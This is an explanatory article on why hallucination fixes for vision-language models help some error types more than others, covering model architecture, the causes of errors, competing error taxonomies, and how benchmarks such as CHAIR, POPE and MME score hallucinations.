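# Why hallucination fixes for vision-language models help some error types far more than others

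## How a vision-language model answers, and where a fix can act

A vision-language model is a program that takes an image and some text and produces text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Their answers are often fluent but wrong. A hallucination is a statement in the output that the image does not support. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an inconsistency between the generated text and the visual input, usually about an object, an attribute or a relation. Many published methods aim to reduce hallucination, and each acts at a particular point between the image and the answer. What a method can achieve depends on the information available at that point.

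### From picture to next word

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* that vision-language models sometimes answer "yellow" when shown a picture of a blue banana and asked what colour it is.

Most open vision-language models have three parts. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which remains a common test model in hallucination research. The first part of LLaVA-1.5 is CLIP, an image encoder that learned from captioned web images to score how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called its features.

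The second part is the connector, or projector, which converts image features into vectors the same length as the language model's word vectors. The original LLaVA used a single matrix for this. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) writes the conversion as H = WZ, where Z is the image features, W is a matrix learned in training and H is the resulting "visual tokens". LLaVA-1.5 replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network.

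The third part is a language model, which works on tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains that the visual tokens go in front of the question's tokens, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. It has no access to the pixels, so it cannot recover a detail that the encoder and connector dropped.

Newer models keep this layout. In Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025), which has up to 235 billion parameters, the connector compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one visual token, and extra connectors feed features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The order of training is also much the same. Developers start with a language model trained only on text, train only the connector at first, and then train more of the system on images and text together. The language model has therefore already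 learned strong associations about bananas from text before it is trained on pictures of them.

Inside the language model, each layer updates a vector, called a hidden state, at every position in the row. The attention mechanism sets how much each position draws on the others. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token it could produce next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

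Suppose there are only two candidates, "blue" with a logit of 2.0 and "yellow" with 1.5. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 62% and 38%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the model answers "blue" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same model, given the same picture, answers "yellow" in about 38 runs out of 100. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), also describes temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities by dividing the logits before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 73% and 27%. The model adds the chosen token to the row and repeats the computation for the next one.

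If the logit of "yellow" rises by one point, to 2.5, greedy decoding switches to "yellow" in every run, while sampling still produces "blue" 38% of the time. A small change in scores can therefore flip a greedy answer or leave it unchanged, depending on how close the top scores were.

### Evidence missing, outweighed or badly combined

A model can answer "yellow" for different reasons. The simplest is that the encoder didn't capture the colour. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, call this visual-origin hallucination and tested it by altering the encoder of LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the unaltered model had an average accuracy of 0.842. Added noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder reduced that to between 0.739 and 0.822, and a stronger encoder raised it to 0.864. Feature quality therefore causes some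 of the errors, but the stronger encoder alone added only about two percentage points.

Evidence can also get lost between the parts. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) proposed that the encoder may miss details and that the connector may fail to match good features with the right words. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found something like the second problem in LLaVA. A simple classifier could identify objects almost as well from the features after the connector as from those before it (70.83% against 71.97% on ImageNet, a standard photo collection), but the converted features had almost no similarity to the vectors of the corresponding captions. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a comparable drop with charts. Classifiers could read the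 positions of plotted points from the vision encoder with 100% accuracy, but never quite as well from the language layers of LLaMA-3.2.

Jing and colleagues also ran the reverse test, replacing the image with a correct written list of what was in it. On POPE's object questions, the smaller LLaVA, with 7 billion parameters, went from between 85% and 87% to nearly 100%. On attribute questions it rose only from 64.67% to 68.29%, and on relation questions it fell from 67.57% to 63.2%, when guessing would score about 50%. Jing and colleagues conclude that the encoder and connector are the main source of hallucination. Their results support that for objects. On attributes and relations, the small model still often answered wrongly when given the right information as text, so better visual input would not have been enough. The 13-billion-parameter version improved on both, to 75.41% and 84.30%,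 so part of the problem is a weakness of small language models.

In the second kind of failure, the visual evidence reaches the language model, but the language prior or co-occurrence bias outweighs it. The language prior is the model's expectation of what text usually says, regardless of what the image shows. Co-occurrence bias is the tendency to report an object because it often appears with others in the picture. ReactBench tests the two separately with edited photographs. A skateboard with its wheels erased tests co-occurrence bias, since the board suggests wheels. A squirrel with quills instead of soft fur tests the language prior, since the word "squirrel" alone suggests soft fur.

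Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, measure the prior by giving the model a sentence without the image, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and comparing the probability of the model's preferred word with that of the correct one. If "volleyball" gets 0.6 and "soccer" 0.2, the prior score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. They then supply the photograph, in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball, and ask separate questions about its parts. In cases where Gemma 3 4B stuck with the wrong word, it still passed the check for the correct activity 92.9% of the time and the check on who was doing what 87.5% of the time. But it rejected the misleading alternative (in this example, that the women were playing volleyball) only 16.1% of the time.

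A model that says "yes" to everything would produce much the same pattern in these figures, because the right answer is "yes" in the first two checks and "no" in the last. Liu and colleagues noted this habit in the original LLaVA. It is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the models also did somewhat better on the "yes" questions when the photograph corrected their first guess.

Studies that look inside the model give stronger evidence. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from the hidden states. The probes could already identify the colour a tenth of the way through the layers, scoring above 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did about equally well whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. How strongly the hidden states registered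 the altered colour barely predicted whether the answer would be right (0.528 on the same scale). The paper also reports that the gap between the final logits predicts success, but this is nearly true by definition, since the final logits decide the answer.

The results for counting seem less clear-cut. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of images, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered correctly for 138 of the 197 normal images and 6 of the edited ones. In 49.8% of the cases where it wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe found strong evidence of the true count in the middle layers. The share was 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the remaining cases, the count may have been present more faintly or not at all.

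A successful probe is also limited evidence, because it can show that an encoder registered a change in the image without showing that it captured what the question was about, or that the language model could use the information in that form. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined 83 samples on which a model's answers hardly changed when the image did, and found that probes on six models' own encoders could tell changed images from unchanged ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79.

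A model can also get every fact right and still combine them wrongly. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of cards with prices, weights, colours and compatibility rules, and asked for a selection that satisfied all the constraints. Gemma-3-27B read every individual card correctly, but with eight cards on the grid it gave a valid selection only 19.75% of the time. Providing the same facts as text raised the figure only to 33.50%, so misreading the image can't explain much of the failure. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL picked out cards from a description with 97.50% accuracy but chose valid combinations in only 12.25% of cases, so finding the right card isn't the obstacle either. These puzzles are harder than most questions about a photograph, but counting the chairs in a room or saying which of two cups is nearer also requires the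 model to combine several observations.

### Where a fix can act

A fix can change the training data or objective, for instance by rewarding the better of two answers about the same image. It can also act on attention and hidden states while the model runs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that damps the influence of text within selected attention components without changing the influence of the image. A fix can also adjust the token scores just before the model picks a word. Contrastive decoding, for example, subtracts the scores produced by a deliberately degraded input. Finally, a fix can check the finished answer with a separate tool, such as an object detector, and rewrite whatever fails the check.

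Fixes at these places differ in what they can add. Retraining can teach the system to extract something it used to miss, and an outside detector supplies its own evidence. Changes to hidden states, attention or token scores mostly rearrange what the model has already computed. Wang and colleagues write that the core idea behind methods that edit internal states is that the model already has the necessary information. However, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) observes that most remedies, including many that edit attention, treat visual failures as a missing ability, even though recent analyses find that useful evidence is present but unused.

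Some direct evidence supports matching the fix to the cause. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) tested questions that need outside knowledge, such as which country a pictured palace is in. They trained probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would fail to recognise the subject or fail to recall the fact, and chose the remedy accordingly. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Some of the remedies give the model the information it lacks, such as the name of the palace, so the gain is not a reliable measure of what a fix would achieve without that help.

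The blue banana shows why a fix's effect should depend on the cause of the error. Suppose "yellow" has a logit of 2.5, all from habit, and "blue" has 2.0, with 0.5 from habit and 1.5 from the picture. (Logits in real models don't split this neatly.) A fix that doubles the picture's share raises "blue" to 3.5, so the model answers correctly. If the encoder missed the colour, the picture's share is zero, so doubling it changes nothing and the model still answers "yellow". If the encoder mistook blue for green, the same fix pushes the model towards "green".

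The hypothesis is that a fix which reweights evidence can help only where that evidence is already in the model, so its gains should differ by error type. One reason to expect such differences is that CLIP alone does much better on objects than on attributes or relations. When Jing and colleagues tested it on choosing between a true and a false description, it was right 83% to 87% of the time about objects, but only 61.57% about attributes and 60.22% about relations. The test probably understates what CLIP's features contain, since the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which uses CLIP as its encoder, scored higher than CLIP on two of the three object sets.

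The evidence may need to be present in the model for a fix to work, but its presence may not be enough. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct the colour errors by nudging hidden states towards the image, in a setting where probes could read the colour almost perfectly by the middle layers. Accuracy rose by at most 3.8 points, and the best setting for each of three models removed between about 14% and 29% of the errors. The hypothesis would be in doubt if a method that only adjusts token scores improved accuracy on counts and relations as much as on object existence, provided the gain didn't come from something simpler, such as the model saying "no" more often.

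## How errors are sorted into types

To test whether a fix helps some error types more than others, researchers need a way to sort errors, but they don't agree on one. *RelCheck* (2026) describes the usual three types: object-level errors (an object invented or left out), attribute-level errors (the wrong colour, count or state) and relational errors (the wrong position or interaction). The boundaries between these types vary from paper to paper, so a miscount may be an attribute error in one and an object error in another.

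### The main schemes

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a benchmark of 1,004 images that sorts errors by whether they concern objects, attributes or relations. Annotators listed every visible object, including background such as carpet and floor, then recorded attributes of state (such as colour and shape), number and action. Each attribute entry pairs the right value with a wrong one, such as "lie" and "run" for a dog, so that questions can test either. Relation covers only whether two objects touch, which is much narrower than the word's ordinary meaning. If a model puts a lamp on the wrong side of a bed, for example, AMBER cannot record that as a relation error.

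*MHALO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into twelve types. The six perception types are wrong objects, misread text, and wrong numbers, colours, shapes and positions. The six reasoning types are wrong numerical comparisons, wrong spatial relations, faulty logic, faulty arithmetic, misapplied knowledge and misunderstood questions. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list to train models that mark the wrong words in an answer, name the type of error and explain it.

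MHALO lists position errors under both perception and reasoning because it separates claims about one object from claims about several. A mistake in "The clock is in the top left corner" is a perception error because the sentence concerns only the clock, while a mistake in "The clock is left of the door" is a reasoning error because the sentence compares two objects. Jin and colleagues justify this distinction by arguing that comparing objects takes more than perceiving any one of them.

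*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also separates perception from reasoning, but it defines them differently. It sorts each step in a model's chain-of-thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering, by where the step's information comes from. A perception step takes something from the image or the question, a knowledge step uses a fact the model learned in training, and a reasoning step works on earlier results. The number of objects doesn't affect the label, so noticing that a yellow car is ahead of the driver's own car counts as perception. Working out which way is left for another player in the picture is reasoning, because the model has to change its point of view. One step can have several labels. For example, recognising the Eiffel Tower takes both perception and knowledge.

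*Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of errors. Its benchmark, UniHall, sorts them into three top-level categories: object, instruction and knowledge. Instruction errors include agreeing with a false premise and answering an impossible question, such as what the last digit of pi is. Knowledge errors include made-up references.

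UniHall divides object errors into existence, attribute and relation errors. The attribute type is broad, covering category, number, spatial position, size, state and colour. Saying that a cup is on the table when it isn't counts as an attribute error. So does calling a cat a dog, presumably because the animal is there and only its class is wrong. In AMBER, the same mistake would be an existence error, because the picture contains no dog. UniHall's example of a relation error is a model saying that a giraffe is eating leaves from a tree when it is standing far away from it. It is unclear why the cup's position is an attribute but the giraffe's distance from the tree is a relation.

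Research on fixes groups errors in another way. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used form of contrastive decoding in which the degraded input is a noisy copy of the image. To test it, they grouped existence with count as "object-level" and position with colour as "attribute-level", following earlier work by Yin and colleagues. *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) later adopted the same grouping.

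Papers also classify wrong actions and colours differently. AMBER treats a wrong action as an attribute error, while *OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts invented actions in a fourth category, events. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has two types, "perceptual" for content that is absent from the image and "semantic" for wrong attributes, relations or interpretations. A wrong colour is therefore a semantic error in that paper but a perception error in MHALO. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* uses "object hallucination" for errors in existence, counting, attributes and position, so a reported drop in object hallucination may refer to any of these.

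### One sentence under four schemes

Suppose a picture shows three black dogs to the right of a bench, and a model writes, "Two brown dogs are to the left of a bench." The number, colour and side are all wrong. If the animals were cats, "dogs" would be wrong too. The published definitions would sort these mistakes as follows.

| Mistake | AMBER | MHALO | MM-THEBench | UniHall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
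| "Two" for three | Attribute (number) | Perception (numerical attribute) | Perception (count) | Attribute (number) |
| "Brown" for black | Attribute (state) | Perception (colour attribute) | Perception (recognition) | Attribute (colour) |
| "Left" for right | No category | Reasoning (spatial relation) | Perception (spatial) | Attribute (spatial) |
| "Dogs" for cats | Existence | Perception (object) | Perception (recognition) | Attribute (category) |

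Some of these classifications are debatable. In MM-THEBench, naming the wrong side of the bench is a perception error only if "left" means the viewer's left. If the question meant the left of someone sitting on the bench, the same wrong word could be a reasoning error. The mistake would also fit UniHall's definition of a relation error, which covers invented relationships between several objects.

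For the picture with dogs, AMBER counts two attribute errors, MHALO counts two perception errors and one reasoning error, and UniHall counts three attribute errors. Leng and colleagues' grouping counts one object-level error and two attribute-level errors. If a fix corrected only the side of the bench, its developers could report a gain in reasoning, perception or attributes, or no gain at all, depending on which scheme they used.

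### Errors that depend on other errors

If a model describes two brown cats to the left of a bench as two brown dogs, the only wrong word is "dogs". But Yang and colleagues, for example, check text by splitting it into separate claims that each make sense alone. Here the claims might be that there are dogs, that there are two dogs, that the dogs are brown and that the dogs are left of a bench. Since there are no dogs, all four are false. One wrong word therefore counts as four errors across objects, attributes and relations, and a fix that corrected it would appear to improve all three types.

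MHALO avoids part of this problem by defining a colour error as a wrong colour given to a correctly identified object. Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to relations in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*. In their benchmark, Tri-HE, GPT-4 turns a model's answer into (object, relation, object) triplets, such as (dogs, left of, bench). It then compares them with a scene graph, which lists the objects in the image and the relations between them.

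Write V for the objects in the scene graph, E for its relations and G for its complete triplets. Wu and colleagues define three kinds of mistake for a triplet (v1, e, v2) that is not in G:

- an object hallucination, if v1 or v2 is not in V;
- a relation hallucination, if v1 and v2 are both in V but e is not in E;
- a prediction error, if v1 and v2 are in V and e is in E, but the image doesn't combine them that way.

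A wrong relation therefore counts as a relation hallucination only when both objects are in the image. If the image shows cats rather than dogs, (dogs, left of, bench) counts only as an object hallucination.

The third definition oddly makes the type of an error depend on what else is in the picture. Suppose a model places the dogs left of the bench when they are right of it. If a tree is left of the bench, "left of" is a relation in the picture, so the mistake is a prediction error. If nothing in the picture is left of anything else, the same mistake is a relation hallucination. In practice the distinction seems to disappear, because GPT-4 checks only whether the triplet follows from the scene graph and, if it doesn't, whether the error is in the objects or the relation.

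A triplet has no separate slot for attributes. Wu and colleagues allow an object to be a phrase such as "brown dogs", so a wrong colour can be counted as an object error. This can hide a second error in the same triplet, such as putting the dogs on the wrong side.

Checking the objects first prevents double counting, but it can also make a useful fix look harmful. Suppose a model's answers yield 100 triplets, of which 20 contain a wrong object and 20 of the other 80 have a wrong relation. A fix then corrects all 20 objects and leaves the relations unchanged. If five of the corrected triplets also had a wrong relation, those errors are now counted, and the number of relation errors rises from 20 to 25 although no relation got worse. The relation error rate among triplets with correct objects would be safer to compare, since it is 25% both before and after the fix. Tri-HE's published rates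 are instead calculated over all triplets.

Error types also depend on each other in short questions. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) used 600 questions about computer-generated scenes with known contents, 150 each on attributes, existence, relations and counting. The existence questions asked whether an object with certain attributes was present, so a model that saw the object but mistook its colour could fail one. After checking the questions against the scenes, the researchers removed 94 of the 150 relation questions, 70 because the wording didn't single out one object and 24 because they had more than one right answer. They also removed 23 attribute questions and 21 existence questions, but no counting questions. A relation question is easier to write badly because it has to identify particular objects before it can ask about them, so some low scores on relations may come from faulty questions.

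Errors can also cause one another within an answer. In *Seeing Clearly without Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a strong correlation between invalid reasoning and mistakes about objects or attributes in answers to questions about remote sensing images, such as aerial views of the ground. They suggest that early visual mistakes lead to bad reasoning. That is plausible, but some of the correlation could come from the way they pooled their labels. Three AI models judged each answer, and the answer received every tag given by any judge that found a hallucination in it. If one judge tagged a mistake as a wrong attribute and another tagged the same mistake as invalid reasoning, the answer counted as having both.

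*ZINA* (2026) explicitly models how error types depend on one another. It uses a graph of these dependencies to generate the 20,000 synthetic examples in its dataset.

### Sorting by outcome or by cause

Most of these categories describe what is wrong in the text, but fixes act on causes, and the categories don't match causes one to one. The same language prior can lead a model to call a blue banana yellow and to say a three-legged ostrich has two legs, producing both a colour error and a miscount. A single wrong colour can also have several causes, as in the banana example.

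*PhD* (2024) describes three causes of hallucination. A model may extract too little detail from the image, as when counting small or overlapping objects. It may also follow misleading text accompanying the image, or trust what it learned in training over what the image shows. Leng and colleagues name language priors and statistical bias in the training data as two causes of invented objects, and they designed visual contrastive decoding to counter both.

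Sorting errors by cause can lead more directly to a remedy. Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which models fail on remote sensing images. Sometimes the model's attention is scattered and misses the relevant area, and sometimes it covers the right area but the detail is too small to recognise. A missed boat would be an object error in both cases. Liu and colleagues' method has a stage for each problem. It crops the image to the relevant area, then crops again to enlarge the detail. This raised performance by 2% to 4% and reduced both factual and logical hallucinations by about 10%.

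MHALO separates perception errors from reasoning errors by the content of the mistake, not its cause. If a model puts the dogs on the wrong side of the bench, that is a reasoning error even if the encoder never captured where the bench was. MM-THEBench comes closer to sorting by cause because its labels depend on what each written step draws on, but Huang and colleagues doubt that these steps faithfully explain how models reach their answers. Finding a cause usually takes an experiment, such as Jing and colleagues' test, which replaced images with written lists.

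### How far to rely on the labels

People find it hard to agree on fine-grained error types. Jin and colleagues had three annotators check the labels on the same 100 test examples, including where each error began and ended. Two annotators accepted the labels on 80% of the examples and the third on 76%. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 66% to 76% of the examples. Annotators accepting labels at random at those rates would agree about two-thirds of the time, so the lowest figure is no better than chance. Jin and colleagues say that the annotators usually agreed on whether something was a hallucination but differed on its type, such as whether a wrong number was a misperception or a miscalculation.

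AI models have similar trouble, more with some types than others. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on HalLoc, a separate set of captions with three error types. The model detected 85.4% of object errors and labelled nearly all of those correctly. It detected 64.2% of relation errors but labelled only about half of those correctly. Some of the mislabelling may come from converting MHALO's twelve types into HalLoc's three.

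Telling a model the error type seems to help it correct itself, but only slightly. Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B four rounds of feedback on its answers to 733 questions. It had initially answered 68.76% correctly. Telling it only that its answer might be wrong raised accuracy to 76.81%, and marking the wrong words raised it to 77.63%. Adding the error type, with instructions to match, raised it to 79.40%, and a full explanation raised it to 81.17%. Adding the type and its instructions produced about 13 more correct answers than marking the words alone.

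The best scheme depends on its use. AMBER's simple categories suit cheap comparisons between models, though its relation score should not be taken as a measure of spatial understanding. MHALO suits tools that show users what went wrong, and MM-THEBench suits long chains of reasoning. UniHall covers failures that better use of the image wouldn't fix, such as giving a last digit of pi. Finer categories also need more data. MMHal-Bench, which *Attention Reallocation* (2025) uses, has eight question types, with separate ones for counting, spatial relations and comparisons, but only 96 questions, or 12 per type.

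Reporting results for existence, count, colour and position separately is the most useful way to compare fixes, whatever the larger categories are called. In the layer contrastive decoding paper, the method gained more on existence and position, but it did worse than visual contrastive decoding on count and colour when the test model was Molmo. The paper groups existence with count as "object-level" and position with colour as "attribute-level", so averaging within each group would have hidden the difference between a stronger result and a weaker one.

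## How benchmarks turn each error type into a score

Papers on hallucination fixes often report results on one or more of four tests. CHAIR measures how many of the objects named in a caption are absent from the image. POPE and MME use yes/no questions, and AMBER uses both descriptions and yes/no questions. The tests cover different error types and compute scores differently, so a gain of five points can mean one more correct answer on one test and several hundred on another.

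### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a model answers ten questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The object is present for five of the questions and absent for the other five.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 4 | 1 |
| Object absent | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (4 + 3) / 10 = 70%. Precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, is 4 / 6 = 67%. Recall, the share of present objects that the model finds, is 4 / 5 = 80%. A hallucinated object lowers precision, and an overlooked one lowers recall. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which here is 73%. The yes rate, the share of questions that the model answers "yes", is 60%.

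F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. A program that outputs "yes" for all ten questions without using the images has an accuracy of 50%, but its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%, six points below the model's.

These figures use "yes" as the answer of interest. With "no" instead, the same answers give a precision of 3 / 4 = 75%, a recall of 3 / 5 = 60% and an F1 of 67%. POPE's F1 uses "yes", so low recall on POPE means that a model overlooks real objects. AMBER's F1 uses "no", so low recall there means that a model accepts false statements.

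### CHAIR: the objects named in a caption

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has two versions, and lower is better in both:

- CHAIRi = hallucinated objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

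"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" includes the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a picture with no bench. One of the three objects is wrong, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, an older metric that compares a caption's wording with captions written by people, while a correct caption without the bench scored only 0.54.

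The calculation relies on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined 80 kinds of object. A program uses a list of synonyms to match the object words in a caption to these kinds, so that "player" counts as a person. It then checks the matched objects against the outlined ones and against captions that people wrote for the same picture. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using only one of these sources made the hallucination rate too high, because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out many objects that the annotators outlined.

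CHAIR checks only whether the objects a caption mentions are in the image. A caption that describes three black dogs as two brown ones gets a perfect score, and so does one that invents an object outside the 80 kinds it covers. CHAIRs also counts a caption with one invented object the same as a caption with five, so removing four of the five would lower CHAIRi but not CHAIRs.

CHAIR scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same images. CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8% and CHAIRs from 32.7% to 62.7%, while the average length rose from 64 to 91 words. LLaVA's CHAIRi was slightly lower than MultiModal-GPT's with the first prompt but slightly higher with the second. Since shorter captions can lower CHAIR by themselves,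 Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) also report caption length and recall for their method, GACD, in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*.

Recall here means coverage, the share of things really in the image that a description mentions, but a paper that reports "coverage" may not have measured this. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that its method cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRi on COCO from 17.86% to 12.12% and raised "coverage" from 82.14% to 87.88%. The two figures add up to 100% in every one of the paper's COCO results, so this "coverage" is only the share of mentioned objects that are correct. It is not evidence that the captions became more complete. On AMBER's images, where the paper has a separate coverage figure, the method lowered it slightly, from 51.97% to 51.21%.

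### POPE: is the object there?

Li and colleagues designed POPE to avoid the problems with captions. The standard version has 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. They chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets of 3,000 questions:

- random: any absent object
- popular: the absent objects that are most common in the whole collection
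- adversarial: the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the picture

For a photograph of a dinner table, a random question might be about an elephant, a popular one about a person and an adversarial one about a fork. Li and colleagues had found that, on average, about half of the objects four models invented in captions were among the ten most common in COCO, so they expected the popular and adversarial questions to be harder, and they were. InstructBLIP, an early vision-language model, was 88.73% accurate on the random set, 81.37% on the popular set and 74.37% on the adversarial set.

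Neuhaus and Hein (2025) point out in *RePOPE* that all three sets use the same questions about present objects. InstructBLIP's recall therefore stayed between 93% and 94%, and almost all of the drop came from false "yes" answers. An average over the three sets counts each answer about a present object three times.

POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50% accuracy, but Li and colleagues chose F1 as the main metric. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to 95% to 99% of the questions and had an F1 of 67% to 69%, about what it would have scored by always answering "yes". Fixes can also raise a model's POPE score by changing how readily it answers "yes".

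One argument for POPE is that its scores depend less on prompt wording than CHAIR's do. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA the POPE questions in four wordings, F1 varied much less (a standard deviation of 0.78) than CHAIRi did across four caption prompts (3.22). But LLaVA says "yes" to almost everything, and a model that does this will have nearly the same F1 however the questions are worded, so the result is weaker evidence for POPE than it seems.

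Their evidence that POPE answers match captions is better. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4, another early model, answered "no" about 1,445 objects, and 5 of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP also said "yes" to all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 to 961 of 1,034. These results don't show that every false "yes" would lead to a false caption, because a model can wrongly say "yes" when asked about a fork that it would never have mentioned unprompted.

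POPE requires little visual detail. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, removed 75% of the visual tokens at random, and the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell by only about 3%. The remaining tokens may have carried information from removed neighbours, so the researchers also altered the pictures. When they blacked out the object in question, LLaVA-1.5's yes rate fell from 97% to 87%, though a black silhouette can still reveal the object.

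Replacing the object with something unrelated is a stricter test, since the right answer is then always "no". LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 63% of the time, and five newer models did so 27% to 50% of the time. Every model's accuracy dropped to near chance without an image, so the models do use the image. But they can apparently answer many POPE questions from the general scene, so a gain on POPE is weak evidence that a fix has improved a model's use of detail.

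### Label errors in POPE

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, and some of these are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check every question and agree on an answer. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, COCO's annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, typically because the object was hard to see, such as a person in the background. Another 4.3% were ambiguous because the answer depended on a definition, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and called the result RePOPE.

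Most of the wrong labels in the original POPE are "yes", so it favours models that say "yes" readily. A model that answered every question as the two checkers did would say "no" to at least 9.3% of the questions labelled "yes", which would limit its recall to 90.7%. InternVL2.5-26B had a recall of 93.5%, so part of its score came from saying "yes" to objects that weren't there.

The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. By average F1, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth. InternVL2.5-78B, which was more cautious, rose from twelfth to second. It had said "yes" to 43.7% of the questions, compared with 54.0% for the 26B model. Under the original labels, it had overlooked 254 objects, but under the corrected labels the count was about 78.

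On the random set, the corrections nearly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models. For instance, Ovis2-4B's count rose from 24 to 49. Because the models invented so few random objects, the label errors had hidden about half of their mistakes.

Label errors can also distort comparisons between fixes. If a fix makes a model more cautious, the model loses a point on the original POPE each time it correctly rejects an object that the labels wrongly mark as present. The method in *SpecLook* (2026), which chooses where a model should look more closely, beat a rival by 1.3 points on the adversarial set under POPE's own labels. With corrected labels, the lead grew to 1.6 points with one model and 1.8 with another.

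The source of the labels can change a model's score even when the images stay the same. Li and colleagues also built a version of POPE with labels from SEEM, a program that finds and outlines objects automatically. MiniGPT-4's F1 on the adversarial set was 71.37% with the human annotations and 62.70% with SEEM's, which divide the images more finely.

### MME: existence, count, position and colour

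*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of 14 subtasks, including reading text and recognising celebrities. Work on hallucination often uses only the existence, count, position and colour subtasks, as *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) does. These four are scored separately, so they are useful for comparing how a fix affects each error type.

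They are also very small. Each has 30 images with two questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The score is the sum of two percentages:

score = accuracy over the 60 questions + share of the 30 images with both answers right

MME scores each subtask out of 200 by adding the percentage of questions answered correctly to the percentage of images for which both questions are answered correctly, which Fu and colleagues call "accuracy+". Random guessing gives an expected 50 + 25 = 75 points, while always saying "yes" gives only 50 + 0 = 50. MME is therefore stricter than POPE's F1 on models that always say "yes". In Fu and colleagues' tests, PandaGPT scored exactly 50 on count, position and colour.

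One more correct answer adds 100 / 60 = 1.67 points to accuracy. It also adds 100 / 30 = 3.33 points to accuracy+, for a total of 5, but only if the other answer about that image was already right.

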